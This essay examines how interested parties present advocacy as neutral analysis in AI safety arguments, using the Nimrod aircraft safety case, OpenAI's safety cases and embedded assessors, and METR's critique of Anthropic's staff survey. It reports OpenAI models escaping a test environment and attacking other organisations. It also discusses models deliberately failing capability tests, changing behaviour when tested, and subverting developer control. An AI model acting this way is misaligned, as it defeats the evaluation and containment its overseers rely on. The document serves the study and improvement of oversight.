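# Recognizing advocacy presented as neutral analysis in arguments about AI safety

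## Advocacy, neutral analysis and what a motive proves

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. The term also covers the public debate about how large the danger is and what to do about it. Many participants have a stake in the answer. Laboratories sell the systems, rival firms want rules that suit them, campaign groups need supporters, governments want an advantage over other governments, and all of these groups pay researchers. They often present their arguments as neutral analysis, and their opponents often reply that this is disguised advocacy. The charge is sometimes right, but it groups together several different things, a few of which are harmless.

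Suppose a laboratory announces that its new model refused 97 of 100 requests for help in making a nerve agent. It also says who wrote the requests, gives the previous model's score, and reports that testers got past half of the refusals by rewording the requests. These details help a reader judge the result. If the laboratory left out the rewording result, the 97 would still be true, but the figure would become an argument for releasing the model. A reader couldn't detect the omission from the claim itself and would have to know, or think to ask, whether anyone tried rewording the requests.

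### Four terms, and how they differ from lying

Advocacy means arguing to win support for a conclusion the speaker has already chosen. It is a respectable activity. The political scientist Roger Pielke (2007) writes in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, the last chapter of his book *The Honest Broker*, that advocates have "a noble role in any democracy". For Pielke, an advocate tries to narrow a decision-maker's choices, often to one. An honest broker clarifies or widens them, much as a travel website lists the available flights and lets the customer choose. Pielke later restated this scheme in a newsletter series with the same title as the chapter.

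Pielke objects to stealth advocacy, in which a speaker presents advocacy as neutral analysis. In the blog post *Stealth Issue Advocacy*, Pielke (2010) describes scientists who claim to focus on the science but seek to advance a political agenda. He worries partly about the effect on everyone else, because people who notice this will come to see all scientific advice as politics.

The psychologist Robert MacCoun (1998), in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, drew nearly the same distinction. He thought selective use of evidence was defensible inside an organisation that openly exists to advocate, or inside an openly adversarial system, but a problem when the audience has not agreed to those rules. The philosopher Douglas Walton, in *One-Sided Arguments*, likewise holds that one-sidedness deserves criticism only where people expect a balanced exchange. A defence lawyer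 who leaves out the prosecution's best point is doing the job, but a court-appointed expert who leaves it out is not.

In motivated reasoning, a person's wish for a conclusion steers their reasoning toward it, often without their awareness. The psychologist Ziva Kunda proposed in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) that people who want a conclusion search their memory for beliefs and rules that could support it, and sometimes combine these into new beliefs that support it better. On her account, they feel objective because they do not notice that they have consulted only part of what they know. But they can reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a case that they think would persuade a dispassionate observer. A tidy, well-sourced argument is therefore weak evidence that its author reasoned without a motive, because Kunda's account predicts that a capable person with a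 motive would produce one too.

Experiments that MacCoun reviewed show this process. Charles Lord and colleagues recruited 24 students who favoured capital punishment and 24 who opposed it, and gave them two invented studies, one finding that executions deter murder and one finding that they do not. The researchers swapped the two studies' methods between groups. Students rated the study with the welcome result as the better one, whichever method it used. Much of the effect seems to come from people scrutinising unwelcome results more closely. When Peter Ditto and David Lopez had students take a medical test for a fictitious enzyme, those who got a worrying result were more than twice as likely to test themselves again as those who got a reassuring one. Checking a worrying result is sensible, and the bias lies in not checking a reassuring one too.

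An interested source is a person or organization that stands to gain or lose from what its audience concludes. The term describes the source's position, not its conduct. A laboratory that publishes a scrupulous study is still an interested source, and a professor with no money at stake can practise stealth advocacy out of conviction.

None of this requires lying, which means asserting what one believes to be false. A reviewer for American Scientist noted that Pielke's greatest scorn falls on experts who take sides without admitting it "to themselves or others", and experts who haven't admitted it to themselves are hardly lying to others. MacCoun keeps a separate category, fraud, for people who deliberately fabricate, conceal or distort evidence. The nerve-agent announcement could belong there if someone cut the rewording result in order to mislead, but an employee may also have left it out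 because they sincerely thought rewording was a side issue. The published text would be the same in both cases, which is a good reason to criticise the omission but be slow to call it fraud. MacCoun admits that he misjudged people himself when he took it as common knowledge that scientists with tobacco-industry sponsors had sold out. He later learned of surveys in which most of them acknowledged that smoking is addictive and causes lung cancer, though he did not think this excused their professional conduct.

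### Three patterns

Selective technical framing means choosing the measure, threshold, comparison or evidence that favours one conclusion, without saying so. Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, philosophers and students who wrote a 2026 essay on bad arguments about AI, give an example from the environmental debate. Critics of chatbots often point out that a query uses roughly ten times as much energy as a Google search. Kumar and colleagues accept the figure, but it stops being alarming when they add that a year of heavy chatbot use produces about 11 kilograms of carbon dioxide, while the average American's yearly total is about 14 tonnes.

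The second comparison is also a choice. Measuring consumption per user makes an industry look better when its total consumption is growing, and Kumar and colleagues discuss projections that the total will double or triple within five years. Every author has to select, because a report that included everything would be useless. An author with an innocent reason for a selection can state it, and the conclusion usually doesn't depend on the selection. A reader can therefore check whether the conclusion would still hold under the other obvious measure, and whether the author explained the choice.

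A necessity appeal is the claim that a risky act is unavoidable because of rivals, a mission or a deadline. A surgeon who operates on a patient normally considered too frail for surgery, because the patient will otherwise die by morning, makes a necessity appeal and may well be right. The surgeon can also say what the operation is necessary for, what the alternatives were, and why each would fail. When an executive says "we have to release this spring", the question to ask is what the release is necessary for. The goal might be to keep customers or to influence how the whole industry behaves, and either might justify a risk. Once the executive has named the goal, a listener can ask whether it is worth the danger, what evidence rules out the alternatives, and whether an autumn release would serve nearly as well.

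Besides supplying a premise for a necessity appeal, a deadline may make the people making it worse at judging whether the act is necessary. Kunda describes experiments in which people who had to judge in a hurry showed more of the ordinary biases, such as leaning on first impressions.

A speaker shifts the burden of proof by making the other side responsible for supplying evidence, or by raising the standard that side must meet, without justifying the change. "Nobody has shown that this model is dangerous" and "nobody has shown that this model is safe" can both be true of the same model at the same time, and each speaker can treat the missing evidence as support for their own position.

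Still, someone has to bear the burden of proof, and MacCoun explains what could justify placing it on one side. Anyone judging a claim risks accepting a false one or rejecting a true one. Someone who thinks one error is much worse than the other may fairly demand more proof before risking it, as criminal courts do to protect defendants. A regulator who would rather delay ten safe models than admit one dangerous one may demand more proof of safety from developers, while a regulator who fears losing useful technology may demand more proof of danger before restricting a model. MacCoun calls this weighing of errors a policy decision and "not just a scientific decision", so the person making it should defend it to the audience.

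He adds that different fears of error can justify different verdicts, but not different judgements of how strong the same piece of evidence is. A theory about burdens of proof therefore cannot defend a critic who calls a small trial worthless when it favours the laboratory and convincing when it does not. Placing the burden on one side is fair if the speaker gave a reason for placing it there and would accept that reason when it favoured the other side.

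### What a motive shows

Rejecting a belief because of how someone came to hold it is the genetic fallacy, and readers may be tempted to commit it when a source has an interest in the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* entry gives the example of industrialists whose own studies show that their factories pollute within the legal limit. The studies may be sound even though they serve the industrialists' interests.

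*Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) holds that a belief's origin is irrelevant to its truth provided that the belief has an independent justification. In disputes over AI safety, that justification is often missing. Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* page distinguishes a liar's testimony, which deserves little credit, from a liar's argument, which anyone can judge by its premises and logic. A laboratory's safety report usually contains both testimony and argument. Readers can examine the reasoning, but they have to take the laboratory's word for the internal test results it is based on.

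Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, makes a related point in *The Genetic Fallacy*. People who could not work through the possible sequences of moves themselves trusted a move by the chess computer Deep Blue because they understood how it searched for moves. When an audience cannot check an answer, it can judge little except the process that produced it, and an interest in the outcome is part of that process.

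Klement's *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* describes a respectable form of argument that infers a belief's likely truth from the best explanation of why people hold it. The same form of argument can also show that a statement is weak evidence. If the best explanation of a company's assurance is that the company would have issued it whatever the tests showed, the assurance is weak evidence about the tests, but it does not follow that they went badly. Discounting a claim means giving it less weight because of how its source chose what to say, and people easily slip from doing that to believing the opposite.

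In *Is there an argumentum ad hominem fallacy?*, the philosopher Hitchcock thinks that people who raise motives in real disputes seldom mean to refute anything. In 2005, a speaker told an audience that nearly all criticism of climate predictions had backers "with much to lose". Hitchcock asked the speaker what the audience should conclude from this. In the correspondence that followed, he suggested that the remark was a warning to scrutinise the critics' arguments closely, and the speaker agreed at once. Hitchcock finds nothing wrong with such a warning.

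Readers should mostly scrutinize what is missing, because they can check every step of a published argument but cannot see studies that were suppressed or never run. MacCoun cites a drug company that blocked publication of a study finding its product no better than cheaper generic versions. Milder selection can occur without anyone acting in bad faith. In 2023, Microsoft researchers published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, an admiring report on GPT-4, a model from Microsoft's partner OpenAI. Every example in it may be accurate, but Microsoft seems less likely to have published a report by the same team concluding that GPT-4 relied on superficial tricks.

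Suspicion of advocacy can also mislead readers. The quotation collection *motivated cognition* includes one writer's admission that, until about 1990, he rated Communism at 7 or 8 on a ten-point scale of evil, and that he later decided the right score was 10. He was misled by the manner of the people who had said 10 all along, not by sympathy for Communism. They seemed hysterical to him, and he judged their claim by that instead of by the evidence.

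### Charges of motive run both ways

In studies that MacCoun reviews, partisans on both sides of a dispute saw the same news coverage as favouring their opponents. Psychologists think each side finds the other's bias obvious because people take their own view to be how things are, and so attribute disagreement to bias.

Such explanations are easy to find in AI. A laboratory gains if customers and regulators think its product is safe, and it may also gain if investors think the product is powerful enough to be frightening. A critic can therefore find a motive for whatever the laboratory's chief executive says about risk, but a motive that would explain the opposite statement equally well explains very little. Safety groups depend on donations from people who are worried about AI. Kumar and colleagues also accuse the professors, writers and artists whose work AI threatens of growing careless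 about which arguments against it they accept. They say outright that this accusation refutes nothing, and they spend the rest of their essay on the arguments.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) attacks the case that Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares make for expecting human extinction. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a start-up that works to speed up AI development. In early 2026, after a reader reposted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good, one commenter attributed it to motivated reasoning by people with a fortune at stake. Another replied that the same suspicion applied to Yudkowsky and Soares, because MIRI paid them $600,000 and $235,000 a year respectively, and the money would probably stop if they announced that the risk was tiny.

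Commenters in the thread then used many of the common techniques of advocacy. They tended to pick whichever comparison suited them when judging whether $600,000 was a lot. It looked ordinary next to the pay of safety researchers at OpenAI, which one commenter put at up to $460,000 to start plus perhaps another $500,000 in shares, but enormous next to the pay for quasi-academic research jobs. One participant wanted a strong argument from anybody who claimed that predicting doom pays. Another replied that the first participant had the burden of proof.

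Barnett and Yudkowsky were more generous than their supporters. Barnett called the claim that money shapes Yudkowsky's views very weak, and conceded that the same claim about himself was more plausible from the outside, since he stood to profit far more. In his defence, he pointed to hundreds of comments and posts, from 2023 onward, in which he had expressed the same scepticism before he had a company to promote. Yudkowsky described a one-time gift of cryptocurrency, which he understood was meant partly to make him secure enough to change his mind. He also recalled twice sharply changing MIRI's public mission.

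Such evidence is useful because a view that someone held before the money arrived cannot have come from the money, though the money may help to sustain it. A commenter made the sharper objection that Barnett's defence showed he was not deceiving his readers, whereas motivated reasoning is largely self-deception. That is correct, but it applies equally to Yudkowsky, the commenter and anyone else with a view on the question, which is why continuing the thread could not settle anything. Well into the discussion, the person who had brought up the MIRI salaries complained that only one comment had addressed the substance of the essay.

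## The Nimrod aircraft safety case and OpenAI's safety cases for AI training

The people who argued about salaries at MIRI were able to read the essay they were arguing about, but outsiders usually can't read a company's reasoning when it decides that a dangerous system is safe enough to run. Several industries deal with this by requiring the company to write its reasoning down.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and the car industry and healthcare have since adopted it. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* recommends safety cases for the most advanced AI models.

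The organisation that wants to run a system usually writes its safety case or pays someone to write it. The safety case is therefore open advocacy from an interested source. This becomes a problem when the people who write or approve it treat it as a neutral finding that the system is safe.

### Claims, evidence and assumptions

The author of a safety case starts with one main claim and splits it into sub-claims that would together establish it. The splitting continues until each sub-claim is narrow enough for evidence to support it directly. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, work with a template for an AI model that its developer believes is too weak to be of much use to hackers. The template supplies the main claim and the two sub-claims below. Suppose a developer fills in the rest like this:

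- **Main claim:** Deploying the model does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk.
  - **Sub-claim A:** The model would not make attackers better at conventional cyberattacks, even without its safeguards.
    - Evidence: In a trial, people who had the model broke into no more systems than people who did not.
    - Assumption: The people in the trial were about as skilled as real attackers.
  - **Sub-claim B:** The model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack.
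    - Evidence: The model failed every test that required it to invent an attack.
    - Assumption: The model was trying to pass.

If the model recognised the tests and failed them on purpose, every result in the tree would still be accurate, but neither sub-claim B nor the main claim would be supported. Safety engineers call this kind of doubt a defeater. A developer who writes down the assumption that the model didn't do this shows critics where to look for a defeater.

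Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety engineering, found a different weakness in the same template. Its author attached evidence directly to the sub-claim about new attacks, with no argument for why that evidence was enough.

The wording of the main claim also needs checking. Barrett and colleagues point out that a developer can claim that a model poses no cyber risk, which is hard to support, or that the chance of damage above some sum is below some percentage, which is easier to support. The second claim may well be more honest, but a reader who skips to the evidence could miss how limited the claim is.

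The tree is an inability argument, meaning an argument that the model is not capable of the harm. Once a model is capable of it, the developer has to argue instead that safeguards would stop the model or that the model can be trusted not to try.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded, killing all fourteen people on board. The British government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009. He concluded that escaped fuel had most likely reached a hot-air duct in a bay beside one of the fuel tanks. The duct was part of the original design, but engineers had later added mid-air refuelling equipment and a cooling system that used the duct in flight, both of which made a fire there more likely.

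The Nimrod had a recent safety case. Between 2001 and 2005 the manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases, listing the hazards and assessing them. A project team at the Ministry of Defence carried out the third phase, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave thought this exercise had been the best chance to prevent the accident.

When BAE handed over its work in 2004, it had left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open", meaning nobody had yet shown they were under control. About 30 per cent were "unclassified", meaning nobody had rated the risk. For many of them, BAE recommended only that someone do further work. Haddon-Cave found that BAE had deliberately kept the scale of this unfinished work from its customer. The project team then had to rate the remaining hazards, and it rated the fire risk from the hot-air duct as tolerable.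 QinetiQ failed to check BAE's risk ratings but still signalled its agreement.

Haddon-Cave thought that behind all this was a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had been flying for some thirty years. Because people already believed the aircraft was safe, they treated the safety case as paperwork.

Thirty years of flying was real evidence of safety. But the fire needed fuel to escape in the wrong place while the duct was hot, and a fleet can fly for decades before those conditions coincide. The early years of the record also predated the later additions to the aircraft. The safety case was the obvious place to test how far anyone could rely on that record, but this was impossible while the record was its starting point.

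The assumption also shifted the burden of proof. A safety case is supposed to make the operator show that each hazard is under control. Once the people responsible had accepted the work with so many hazards unresolved, an unexamined hazard counted as acceptable until somebody showed otherwise. Nobody had to argue for this change, and probably few of those involved noticed they were making it. Hiding the number of open hazards from a customer is deception, but the project team may well have rated the duct as tolerable in good faith.

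### Does arguing for safety bias the people who do it?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought the method was partly at fault. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argued that asking people to show that a system is safe invites confirmation bias, the tendency to seek evidence for what one already believes and overlook the rest. An engineer asked to work out how the aircraft could kill its crew is more likely to look hard at a hot duct near a fuel tank than one asked to argue that the aircraft is safe. Leveson wanted safety work to start by looking for dangers. If Kunda is right that people who reason toward a conclusion they want still feel objective, good intentions offer little protection against this bias.

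Haddon-Cave proposed renaming the safety case a "risk case", so that the people writing it would have to think about what might go wrong. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. An influential paper by Clymer and colleagues later suggested that AI companies review a risk case alongside each safety case, and Feakins and colleagues cite the Ministry's rejection as a reason against this. That objection seems weak by itself, because a ministry can reject a good idea, and because Clymer and colleagues want to add a risk case to the safety case, whereas Haddon-Cave wanted to replace it.

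Defenders of safety cases mostly accept that the bias exists and try to design around it. Barrett and colleagues recommend using challengers, some from outside the company, whose explicit goal is to find flaws in the developer's reasoning. This is a reasonable answer to Leveson, but the Nimrod also had an outside adviser, QinetiQ. QinetiQ's independence achieved nothing because QinetiQ did not do the checking. Challengers need enough access to find faults and a reason to look for them.

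Barrett and colleagues also want developers to say how confident they are in a claim, where most safety cases simply assert it. They tried this on a fragment of the cyber safety case with seven components, all of which had to hold. If the components are independent of one another, the chance that all seven hold is the product of their separate chances. To be 95 per cent confident in the whole fragment, a developer must be about 99.3 per cent confident in each component:

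0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95

If confidence in each of the seven components is 95 per cent, confidence in the whole fragment is about 70 per cent. A full safety case has far more components. With a hundred of them, each at 99.3 per cent, it would be about as likely to fail as to hold.

Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers can reach 99.3 per cent on questions about the future. A developer can improve the odds by supporting the same claim with several independent arguments. If two such arguments each have a 90 per cent chance of being sound, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one is. But two arguments that both depend on the model having tried to pass its tests are not independent, and both fail if it wasn't trying. A developer with a stake in the result can also convince itself of a 99.3 per cent figure as easily as it can convince itself that a model is safe. Barrett and colleagues found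 the numbers hard to justify but thought that estimating them could still improve a safety case, because it makes people look for the weakest component.

### OpenAI's guidelines

OpenAI turned to safety cases after its AI models escaped from a testing environment in 2026 and attacked other organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), two employees had warned top executives months earlier. The executives told them that the tests had to move forward as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. This was a necessity appeal based on the company's own release schedule.

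OpenAI published its guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, on 28 September 2026, the day before that report appeared. They say that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI describes a full safety case as an "aspirational north star" and doubts that AI developers can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. That is candid, but a distant ideal can't stop a training run, so the guidelines should be judged by what they require in the meantime.

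*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese financial journalist 卜, sets out those demands. The document must cover how the company trains the model to behave as intended, contains it during training, and monitors its behaviour. The training team must review its data and reward system for flaws that would teach the model to cheat. It must also track whether the model notices that it is being tested and changes its behaviour, the assumption sub-claim B relied on.

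Another staff member then writes a dissent report, pointing out holes in the argument and estimating the risk separately, and the training team has to respond. The document next goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Auditors and internal oversight bodies, such as the Safety and Security Committee, also get access. If someone discovers a new problem that could invalidate the argument, the company must start a plan to pause every affected run. OpenAI was still putting these rules into practice when it published them.

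The dissent report is a good answer to Leveson because it gives somebody the job of arguing the other side. The individual vetoes also help, because one worried executive can stop a run. They help much less if all the reviewers share an assumption, as the Nimrod's reviewers did, and everyone with a veto works for a company that wants the run to go ahead. OpenAI also holds the senior leader of a training run accountable for its safety case and for any incident, and considers this in performance reviews. That gives the leader a reason to prevent incidents, and perhaps also to describe a borderline one as minor.

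OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a statement of 18 November 2026, extends the approach beyond training. It requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. The emphasis shifts from containing the model during research, to testing and monitoring it while staff use it, to protecting the public from misuse.

Feakins and colleagues compare AI safety cases with those in older industries and think that most AI safety cases rely on the wrong sort of evidence. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made decisions throughout its development to reduce the chance of harm. They fire birds at it before release, but that test is one step among many. In published AI safety cases, developers tend to argue that a finished model is safe because they looked for problems and didn't find any. Feakins and colleagues want the argument to begin with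 the first design decisions and continue until the system is retired. Otherwise, they warn, developers risk "paper safety", in which a safety case is only a rubber stamp for a decision.

Feakins and colleagues have a professional interest in persuading AI companies to adopt their field's methods, but anyone can check their complaint against the published templates. The complaint only partly applies to OpenAI's guidelines, which cover models still in training but not the start of development. By the time reinforcement learning starts, the company has already chosen the model's architecture. They want managers to weigh the dangers of a new architecture before anyone builds it, for instance if it would make the model's reasoning harder to read.

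Researchers also disagree about whether a safety case should cover the company as well as the model. Feakins and colleagues read an earlier paper by Hilton and colleagues as implying that arguments about a developer's culture matter only for weaker systems. They think such arguments matter more as systems grow more capable. The ignored warnings at OpenAI support their view, because no test of the model would have revealed that executives were overruling the people who worried about security.

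### The embedded assessors

OpenAI says that outside assessors add protection against "self-confirmation", which is close to Leveson's point. On 12 September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. Ten days later the company published principles for outside assessors, one of which gives it time to fix findings before anyone publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This delay makes sense for a security hole that attackers could use, but it is harder to defend for a finding that the company's reasoning is poor.

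OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four organisations. One of them, Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, is sending six people for four months to examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' control, that hard tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. These could be the sub-claims of a safety case. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had proposed that outsiders try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims in this way.

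METR, which tests advanced models and reviewed Anthropic's AI research earlier that month, will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that the company's tests missed. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, has six weeks from early December to judge how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour, and may read some of the safety case documents. Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers but also plans to publish findings.

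The publication rules are a compromise. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This would apply if, for example, an engineer mentioned over lunch that a monitoring system was off for a week. If OpenAI declines to confirm such information, Apollo may tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to describe these limits an essential part of the agreement.

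Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a tighter rule. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. Safety cases for training are mostly about these models, so the public won't see the results for which it most needs an outside opinion. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete results.

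OpenAI's protocols for the programme include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends, partly to screen them for conflicts. Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work, and he relays a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down, which is some evidence of independence.

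Apollo has an interest as well. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the finished model could not have caught the failure behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. The same post says Apollo had been taking steps to become an embedded evaluator. The argument looks sound, and it matches what Feakins and colleagues say about engines. But an assessor that hopes for more access next year has a reason to stay on good terms with the company that grants it, and Transluce already intends to return in early 2027.

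NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported objections to the terms. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, which might show what staff worry about among themselves. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

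The critics are right that Altman did not keep his promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz agrees, but is glad the programme exists because nobody forced OpenAI to start it.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired, saw the risk a month earlier. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they urged the company's oversight bodies to hold it to Altman's promise. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to give auditors much more limited access. Wang had co-led the safety cases programme. All three had a grievance, and Balesni had an old tie to one of the assessors as a founding member of Apollo, but readers can check their prediction. OpenAI kept METR and offered less access than Altman had promised, though outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals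 had anything to do with it. The next evidence should come from Transluce, which has committed to publishing what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

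## Anthropic's staff survey on automated AI research

In February 2026 Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, published the first in a planned series of reports on the catastrophes its models might cause. A short section of the *Risk Report* (2026) covers the risk that AI models will take over so much research that technology advances dangerously fast. Anthropic rated this risk "very low" for Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time. In May it let METR, an outside organisation that later joined OpenAI's embedded assessments, review the section. METR agreed with the rating but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish it.

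Anthropic had three worries about automated research. A country with a large lead in AI could turn it into a lead in weapons and surveillance. Models with dangerous goals could use the technology they were developing to take control away from people. And if AI automated AI research, models might improve so quickly that many other risks would follow. Anthropic's best guess was that automated research was the most likely of the threats it considered to transform the world, so rating the risk "very low" needed good support.

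### From saturated tests to a survey

Anthropic's argument went roughly like this:

1. A catastrophe of this kind requires a model that can fully automate research in an important field.
2. AI research can serve as an early warning for the other fields, because Anthropic understands it best.
3. Opus 4.6 can't do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, so it is far from automating all of the company's research.
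4. The risk of catastrophe is therefore very low.

Nearly all the evidence concerned step 3, and most of Anthropic's tests were no longer useful for assessing it. Opus 4.6 got the top score or close to it on most tasks in one in-house machine-learning set. Researchers call such a test saturated, because a stronger model could hardly score any higher. A second in-house test used scaled-down versions of real research projects. Its designer had judged that a score below 0.6 would rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. The test therefore could not rule out that the model was as good as an entry-level researcher, though the score didn't prove that it was.

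Two other measurements were somewhat reassuring. The model solved only about 21 of 45 hard problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing software, though that is only part of research. Anthropic also estimated, with low confidence, that its models had been improving at a fairly steady pace.

Anthropic asked 16 members of its technical staff whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software that runs a model and organises its work). It reported that none of them thought it could. Staff thought the model couldn't manage itself through a vague, week-long task and didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities. Their estimates of how much it raised their own productivity ranged from 30 to 700 per cent. Different jobs may explain some of that range, but it suggests that staff impressions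 are a rough way to measure a model.

On the page for its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for matching safeguards to dangerous capabilities, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged on 10 February that ruling out the relevant threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Partly for that reason, it had already promised to publish a sabotage risk report for each much stronger model, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. The February rating of "very low" conveys much less of this doubt.

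### What "below 50 per cent" can show

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* identified a serious flaw in the survey's most important question. The lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was 45 per cent would have chosen the same answer as one who thought it was one in a thousand.

All sixteen employees would have chosen the lowest answer whether they privately put the chance of success at 40 per cent or at 1 per cent. The survey therefore can't distinguish a staff that thinks the model will probably fall short from one that thinks it almost certainly will. Surveying more people wouldn't fix this, because 1,600 employees who put the chance at 40 per cent would also all have chosen the lowest answer.

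Anthropic could fairly reply that the chance of a capable model is not the chance of a catastrophe. Say that a model able to replace a junior researcher would lead to catastrophe one time in a hundred. The two beliefs then give very different risks:

- 40 per cent × 1 per cent = 0.4 per cent, or 1 in 250
- 1 per cent × 1 per cent = 0.01 per cent, or 1 in 10,000

The first figure is hard to call very low when the possible harm includes humanity losing control of civilisation, though someone might describe the second that way. In any case, Anthropic didn't give a figure for the second factor. It called the worst effects "at least plausible" once AI could automate nearly all research, said its staff had no agreed estimate, and based the rating on limits to the model's capabilities, which the survey was supposed to establish.

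Anthropic's better defence is that replacing a junior researcher is much easier than automating all research. The chance of full automation must therefore be lower than whatever chance the sixteen had in mind for replacing a junior researcher. But nobody estimated how much lower, and METR thinks step 1 uses the wrong threshold anyway. If models did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analysed the results, while people only chose the overall direction, AI could still advance far faster than before, which was Anthropic's concern.

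METR treated the small sample as a minor problem. If 17 per cent of technical staff had thought the model could do the job, a random sample of sixteen would have included none of them about one time in twenty. Anthropic didn't sample at random, though it included people in infrastructure and maintenance roles to get a more representative group.

Exact percentages might not have been reliable either. A trial METR ran in 2025 had made it doubt that people can judge how AI affects their work. Experienced programmers in the trial believed that AI tools had made them about 20 per cent faster, when the tools had slowed them down by 19 per cent. If Anthropic's staff overrated AI in the same way, Opus 4.6 was weaker than they thought and the rating was safer. But METR especially doubted that staff who had spent little time with a model could judge how much better it might do with improved tools.

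METR recommended adding an answer such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people write in any percentage. Either change would have taken almost no effort. Anthropic published the 50 per cent figure in its table of evidence, so a careful outside reader could have spotted this flaw in February.

### The five follow-up conversations

Anthropic shared the questionnaire with METR privately, so other outsiders couldn't have seen its wording. The title was "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", where ASL-4 is a level in Anthropic's safety rules. Staff read at the start that their answers would be a main input on "ruling out or in ASL-4". The key question was in a table about junior researcher capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

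METR thought it reasonable to tell people what a survey was for, and the wording "ruling out or in" is even-handed. But METR was concerned that the title and opening might make staff somewhat more likely to give answers that ruled out ASL-4. The phrase in the table seems worse, because respondents see what the company expects before they answer. METR rated both issues as minor.

Even with this wording, five of the sixteen participants didn't choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic messaged them directly to clarify what they had meant, and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic disclosed this in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, the technical document released with the model. The table in the Risk Report gives only the final result, that no participant believed the model met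 the threshold.

Checking whether people understood a question is good practice, but Anthropic followed up only with those whose answers implied more risk. Students in Ditto and Lopez's enzyme experiment similarly repeated the test mainly after a worrying result. If some of the other eleven employees had also misread the question, nobody would have found out, so the follow-up could only move the count toward reassurance. METR added that an employee may feel more pressure in a conversation than on a form. METR saw only summaries of the conversations, and nothing in them suggested that anyone had pushed hard.

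One of the five never gave a direct answer. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but Anthropic's summary implied that they had said no. METR proposed a more accurate description, in which one participant did not directly answer the question and the other fifteen, after follow-up, put the chance below 50 per cent.

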